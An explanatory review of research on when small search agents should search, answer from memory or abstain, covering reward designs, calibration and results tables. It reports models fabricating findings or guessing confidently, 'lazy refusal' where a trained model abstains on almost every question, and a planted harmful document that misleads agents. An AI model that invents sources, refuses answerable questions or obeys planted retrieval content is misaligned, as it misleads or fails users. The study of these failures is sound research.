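Some developers conclude that a system shouldn't rely on a small model's own judgment of what it knows. *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) describes a system in which a model with 2 billion weights looks up every factual question in a store of encyclopedia-style articles. If the store has nothing similar enough, a larger "teacher" model writes a new article, which the system keeps for later questions.

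Hovagimian considered having the small model try to answer from memory first, but rejected the idea. On 250 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test, the model answered 28% incorrectly without refusing or hedging, so its wording didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A usable signal might still exist elsewhere, such as in token probabilities or a trained gate, but the paper doesn't compare *Evolve* with a version that has one.

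Even so, the design makes sense for a model this weak. On 750 questions in three sets, its accuracy was 20 to 33% from memory and 60 to 84% with the store. When a model is wrong at least two-thirds of the time, a good source is nearly always worth consulting, and a gate could avoid only a small share of the lookups. The page-view thresholds also had small models searching almost every time. The design makes less sense for stronger models such as GPT-5.5, whose answers can get worse when they search.

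*Evolve* still leaves some of the decision to the small model, which sorts each message into factual, coding or conversational. Only factual messages go to the store. Arithmetic counts as conversational, so the model does it unaided. Coding questions skip the store because Hovagimian found that its articles, which describe software without giving working examples, made the model's code worse. That exception is based on whether retrieval helps, although a person judged this in advance for the whole category.

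The system handles changing facts by giving each article an expiry time, rather than relying on the small model's confidence. The teacher sets this time when it writes the article, based on an estimate of how long the facts will stay current. It might be 30 minutes for fast-moving data and a year for stable facts. If a question brings up an expired article, the teacher updates it before the small model answers. This method depends on the teacher's estimate and on the teacher having current information when it writes the update.

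## Can training teach a model when to search and when to admit ignorance?

The gates in the last section work from outside the model. Training can instead teach the model to make the decision itself as it writes. An early example is *Toolformer* (2023), in which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a search engine, a calculator and several other tools.

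In "Toolformer", researchers had GPT-J insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. One sentence was "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City." Asking a question-answering tool for Pittsburgh's other name returns "Steel City", which makes the end of the sentence much more likely. Asking which country Pittsburgh is in returns "United States", which doesn't help. If GPT-J gave "Steel City" a probability of 10% without a call and 90% after reading the first result, its loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) would fall from 2.30 to 0.11. The researchers kept a call if the loss fell by more than a set threshold.

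This test measures whether a call is useful, so a call fails if the model could already predict the text or if the tool returned nothing helpful. But the finished model has to decide whether to call before it sees the result, and it tended to call too rarely. When completing one set of factual statements, it called a tool about 40% of the time. When software started a call whenever the token that starts one was among the ten most likely next tokens, the rate rose to about 98% and accuracy rose from about 48% to 53%.

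### Rewarding only right answers

Most recent search agents learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Under this reward, "I don't know" always earns 0, while a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, so the model should always guess. The reward also gives the model no incentive to search less, as in Zeng and colleagues' training without a penalty for tool calls. The same reward may have encouraged Search-R1 to report findings it had never seen.

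GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each question. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If five attempts to name the capital of France all earn the same reward for being correct, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing about whether to search, even if three attempts searched and two didn't. If all five attempts at an impossible question earn a reward of 0, an attempt that admitted ignorance scores no higher than the rest.

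*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. The model searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could answer correctly from memory.

### Teaching the decision directly

One approach is to train the model on examples of good decisions. For *SMART* (2025), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues built a set of more than 3,000 questions with reasoning divided into steps. Each step relies on either the model's knowledge or a tool, and the annotations explain why a tool is needed. Models trained to imitate this reasoning used tools 24% less and performed over 37% better. But the researchers used the same annotations to train models of very different sizes, so the annotations can't reflect what each model knows.

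AdaSearch trains a model to judge whether it needs to search, using labels based on the model's own answers. In the first stage, the model practises answering under two prompts, one that requires it to use only memory and one that lets it search. A right answer under either prompt earns a reward of 1. The researchers then sample several answers from memory to each question. If at least half are right, they label the model's knowledge sufficient ("yes"), and otherwise "no". In the second stage, the model reasons about whether its knowledge is sufficient, replies "yes" or "no", and earns a reward of 1 if the reply matches the label. When the trained model is used, it gets the memory-only prompt if it replies "yes" and the search prompt if it replies "no".

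Lin and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion weights each on 8,192 questions, half easy and half hard, and let them search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They compared AdaSearch with IKEA and with a simple penalty that cuts the reward for a right answer by 0.05 per search. IKEA gives a bonus for right answers that used few searches and a smaller one for wrong answers if the model searched. The table shows the Qwen model's averages over seven question sets. The last column is the average of two rates: how often the model skipped searching when its memory was enough, and how often it searched when its memory wasn't.

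| Training | Right answers | Searches per question | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | 50.0% |
| Penalty per search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 69.7% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 70.3% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 76.3% |

AdaSearch made the best decisions about when to search and ran a third fewer searches than Search-R1, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. IKEA ran about a fifth fewer searches than AdaSearch, and its accuracy was another 0.7 points lower, so the choice between them depends on how much accuracy is worth giving up to search less. Searching less also reduces exposure to bad pages. When the researchers planted a harmful document in the results of the first search, it misled Search-R1 91.7% of the time and AdaSearch 76.7%.

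AdaSearch's labels record only whether the model needs to search, not whether searching would find an answer. On a set of questions that nobody can answer, AdaSearch searched every time, and Lin and colleagues scored this as 100% correct because the model couldn't have answered from memory. Xie and colleagues, who studied over-searching, would count many of those searches as waste. AdaSearch had learned to recognise what it didn't know, but its training didn't teach it that some answers can't be found.

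### Rewards for each state of knowledge

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Within?*, bring in the search results as well. Their method, KbPO, counts a question as known if at least three of five answers from memory are right. During training, another language model scores the retrieved text from 0 to 1, and the text counts as useful at 0.5 or above. A judge then classifies how the agent used its sources, and the reward depends on which of four cases applies:

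| | Useful text retrieved | No useful text retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | +1.0 for combining memory with the text | +0.2 for answering from memory |
| **Unknown** | +1.0 for relying on the text | +0.5 for refusing, −1.0 for answering |

An agent that ignores useful text loses 0.5. These rewards are added to the ordinary reward for a right answer, apparently with a weight of 0.2. If so, an agent that neither knows the answer nor finds it gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for refusing. If it guesses with a chance p of being right, it gets p − 0.2 on average, so it should refuse when p is below 0.3. Under Search-R1's reward, it should always guess.

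However, the rewards don't discourage unnecessary searches. The judge scores empty text as useless, so an agent that answers a known question without searching gets at most 0.2 for its behaviour, compared with up to 1.0 if it searches first and finds useful text. KbPO therefore teaches an agent what to do with search results more than whether to search.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on questions derived from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They report a failure rate, which is 100 minus the sum of the answer score and the percentage of refusals. The 7B model's failure rate, averaged over nine question sets, was 58.0% with KbPO and 69.3% with Search-R1. It counts every refusal as a success, so a model that refused every question would have a failure rate of zero.

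On the 3B model, KbPO's average answer score was 21.6 and it refused 14.1% of questions, for a failure rate of 64.3%. Search-R1's failure rate was 72.2%, so its answer score and refusals added up to 27.8. If Search-R1 rarely refused, as its training would suggest, its answer score was higher than KbPO's. KbPO's lower failure rate therefore doesn't mean it answers more questions correctly, though it may still be preferable where wrong answers do harm.

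### A search as an admission of ignorance

*Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) describes a way to teach models to abstain without labelling any questions as known or unknown. The method, MASH, rewards right answers and penalises searches, so the model should search only when it can't answer alone. If a search tool is available, the model uses it, and if not, its request to search counts as "I don't know".

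In tests on three sets of questions, Gul and colleagues found that MASH improved accuracy on multi-step questions by 7.6% over earlier methods for efficient search. Its abstention was competitive with that of methods that require determining in advance what the model knows.

In theory, the choice not to search should be a poor sign of knowledge when the model neither knows the answer nor can find it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each search loses 0.2. If searching would raise the chance of being right from 10% to 80%, the model can expect 0.6 points from searching and 0.1 from guessing, so it searches. If the question is what Shakespeare ate on his tenth birthday, searching wouldn't help and would still lose 0.2, so the model does best by guessing. Someone who took the absence of a search as a sign of knowledge would then trust the guess. The sign is more reliable if the model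 can't foresee which searches will fail, which seems to be the usual situation.

Training a model to search sparingly doesn't teach it to state its confidence accurately as a number. When Xuan and colleagues tested MASH on Natural Questions, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 3B Qwen model's stated confidence only from 0.528 to 0.479. With a 4B model, ECE rose from 0.452 to 0.543 and accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.3%.

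### Agents that have to inform one another

In collaborative self-play, a model's estimates affect other agents. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) set up groups of three agents, all running the same Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. One agent receives a question but has no tools. It can ask two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Each helper decides whether to search, then gives an answer, which it can mark as a hedge, meaning that it is unsure.

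In one example, two helpers are asked where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One searches and answers "Forges de Pompey". The other has no suitable tool, so it guesses Australia and marks the guess as uncertain. The agent they are helping picks the confident answer, which is right. The group earns a reward for the final answer, minus a penalty for each search. The researchers then train the model on the sequences of actions that earned the most on average, which reduces the influence of lucky guesses.

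Eisenstein and colleagues use a simplified game to show why helpers should benefit from hedging honestly. Each of two helpers either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. If only one is confident, the group uses its answer. Otherwise, the group picks one of the two answers at random. Suppose that, for a medical question, one helper can search PubMed and the other Wikipedia. A PubMed search leads to the right answer 80% of the time, a Wikipedia search 30% and a guess 25%, and searching lowers a helper's payoff by 0.1. Each cell in the table shows the PubMed helper's average payoff, then the Wikipedia helper's.

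| | Wikipedia helper searches | Wikipedia helper guesses and hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **PubMed helper searches** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| **PubMed helper guesses and hedges** | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The PubMed helper does better by searching, whatever the other helper does, and the Wikipedia helper does better by hedging. In the stable outcome, the confident helper is therefore the one with the better source. If both searches worked about 80% of the time, there would be two stable outcomes, since either helper could search while the other hedged. A hedge would then no longer show that a helper had the worse tool.

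This training rewards the model for estimating how likely a particular index is to contain the answer, which AdaSearch's labels leave out. Eisenstein and colleagues report that the trained model became much better at choosing when to search and when to hedge, even when it worked alone. The task may be easier than it sounds, because a question's subject often shows whether PubMed or Wikipedia is more likely to help. Choosing between two collections on the same subject would be much harder.

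### A reward for honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found rising confidence in wrong answers, also trained search agents to state their confidence accurately. If q is the stated confidence, their reward is

1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one,

where β₁ and β₂ are weights. With both weights at 1, an agent that states 90% earns 1.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is 60%, it earns 0.6 × 1.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.87 on average. Stating 30% also earns 0.87, while stating 60% earns 0.96, the highest possible.

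Honesty is the best policy only because the two weights are equal. If the true chance is p, setting the derivative of the average reward to zero gives the best confidence to state:

q = β₁p ÷ [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)].

This equals p for every p between 0 and 1 only if β₁ = β₂. If the true chance is 60%, doubling β₂ makes 43% the best confidence to state, and doubling β₁ instead makes it 75%. Training with unequal weights would therefore teach the agent to understate or overstate its confidence.

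The researchers compared this reward with a simpler one, 1 for a right answer minus λ times the Brier score. The simpler reward always favours honest confidence, but with λ at 1 it rewards the agent little for improving where it is weak. An honest agent then earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being right. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to its average reward, compared with 0.036 when λ is one third.

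These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 difficult factual questions that weren't in the training data:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (Search-R1) | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Simple reward, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Simple reward, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Two-weight reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

With λ at 1, the agent became almost perfectly calibrated but lost over a third of its right answers. The two-weight reward cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 68% while maintaining accuracy. That was the largest cut across nine combinations of model and question set, and the smallest was 23%.

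Most of the gain came from the simpler reward with λ set to one third. When both weights are 0.5, the two-weight reward is 1.5 times this simpler reward, and GRPO cancels the factor of 1.5 when it divides by the standard deviation. With equal weights, the two-weight reward is therefore equivalent to the simpler one with a particular λ, except in how it interacts with a separate penalty for badly formatted replies.

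The trained agents may also not give finely graded probabilities. For the 4B model, ECE and the Brier score were within 0.001 of each other on all three question sets. The two scores are identical when an agent only ever states 0% or 100%, so this agent may have learned mainly to sort its answers into likely right and likely wrong. That would help a user decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't provide the probabilities needed to judge whether a search is worthwhile.

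### Rewarding "I don't know"

Giving abstention a fixed reward, between those for a wrong and a right answer, can teach a model to abstain on almost every question. The method seems simpler, and if abstaining earns 0.2, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 20%. But in *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search and to abstain at the same time, and with a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

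They call this lazy refusal. Refusing is much easier than completing a series of searches, so a model can learn to refuse before it has learned to search. GRPO probably makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 15 of 16 attempts at a question are wrong and one abstains, the abstention scores about 3.9 after that division, whether its reward was 0.05 or 1. So when every answer is wrong, a tiny reward for abstaining pushes the model towards refusal as hard as a large one.

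Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, makes the reward depend on the question. They first estimate p, the chance that an ordinary search agent gets the question right, and then set the basic reward for abstaining to

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 if p is 5% but only 0.02 if p is 90%. The two options are equally good when p is about 25%, compared with 50% when γ is 1. Training also lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when the model abstains less.

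In the more successful version, the model first imitated 5,000 search sessions from a stronger model. These are averages over three sets of multi-step questions:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

AWA-RL removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lost only 2.3 points of right ones. A fixed reward removed about as many wrong answers but lost 6.4 points. The researchers picked the best of several values of γ, so AWA-RL's advantage may be a little smaller on new tasks. The formula also requires an estimate of how often an agent succeeds at each training question, which takes many attempts. *BAPO* (2026) instead addresses lazy refusal by withholding the reward for "I don't know" early in training.

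Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was much less reliable. When these questions made up 30% of the data, a model without the imitation stage abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model with that stage abstained on only 1.8%. The same data can therefore make a model abstain too often or almost never, depending on its earlier training.

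### Should small models just search?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Search, Do not Guess* that small models shouldn't try to judge what they know. They found that Qwen3-1.7B searched less than larger models, even though it knew less, and often made up answers. Training it to imitate successful sessions from a 32B model didn't help much, perhaps because the larger model sometimes relied on facts that the smaller one lacked.

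They therefore kept only the sessions in which the large model looked everything up, and discarded those with phrases such as "I remember". Training on these sessions raised the 1.7B model's HotpotQA score for overlap with the reference answer from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 47.9 after ordinary imitation. The 32B model scored 60.3. When the researchers replaced 10% of search results with failures, the score of the 1.7B model trained this way fell by 2.3 points, compared with about 12 for the ordinary versions.

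One test of selective searching used a probe trained to estimate whether a model could answer each search query from memory. The model then answered from memory the queries that the probe rated most likely to be answerable. When 10% of queries were handled this way, the 32B model lost 0.6 points and the 1.7B model lost 15.

A 15-point loss is surprisingly large. The small model ran about 2.5 searches per question, so the change affected at most about a quarter of the questions, and the model would have to fail nearly all of them to lose roughly that much. Answering from memory in the middle of a task may have disrupted a model trained never to do so. The test also selected the top 10% of queries even if the model's confidence was low. A gate with a fixed confidence threshold might have skipped very few searches and done little harm.

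The results still agree with Lin and colleagues' on the main point, since Search-R1 gave more right answers than any of the selective methods in their test. For small models with a good index, skipping searches mostly saves money but lowers accuracy somewhat. As with *Evolve*, the conclusion may not apply to stronger models, because all the trained models in this section's tests of search agents have at most 9 billion weights.

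### New tools and new indexes

The gains often carry over to new questions on the same kind of task. SMART kept its accuracy on two unfamiliar question sets with about a fifth of the tool calls. Eisenstein and colleagues report that their model searched and hedged better on two sets it hadn't trained on. But many of these studies use the same copy of Wikipedia for training and testing, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent would perform with a different index.

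Xuan and colleagues moved agents trained on Wikipedia to a live web search service and report that the calibration training still helped, while accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary agents'. Lin and colleagues retrained the model when they changed AdaSearch's retriever, so their result shows that the method works with another retriever but doesn't show whether a trained model can adapt to one. Liu and colleagues' always-search training beat ordinary imitation by almost 10 points on HotpotQA, but not on BrowseComp-Plus, which has its own collection of documents. There, always-search training scored 10.0 and imitation scored 10.1.

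A model's knowledge doesn't change with the search index, so AdaSearch's judgement of whether it can answer from memory should remain valid with any index. But whether it should search may change with the index. Suppose an agent is right 30% of the time from memory, and each search carries a penalty equal to 0.05 of a right answer. With an index that raises its accuracy to 60%, the agent should search. If a company replaces that index with one that raises accuracy only to 32%, the agent shouldn't. An agent trained with the first index will probably keep searching unless it can tell that the second one contains less.

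Collaborative self-play at least gives a model practice with different indexes, but a stricter test would be to remove half the documents from a familiar index and measure how quickly the model adjusts. Abstaining after a search should transfer to a new index more easily than deciding whether to search, because the model can read what the search returned.
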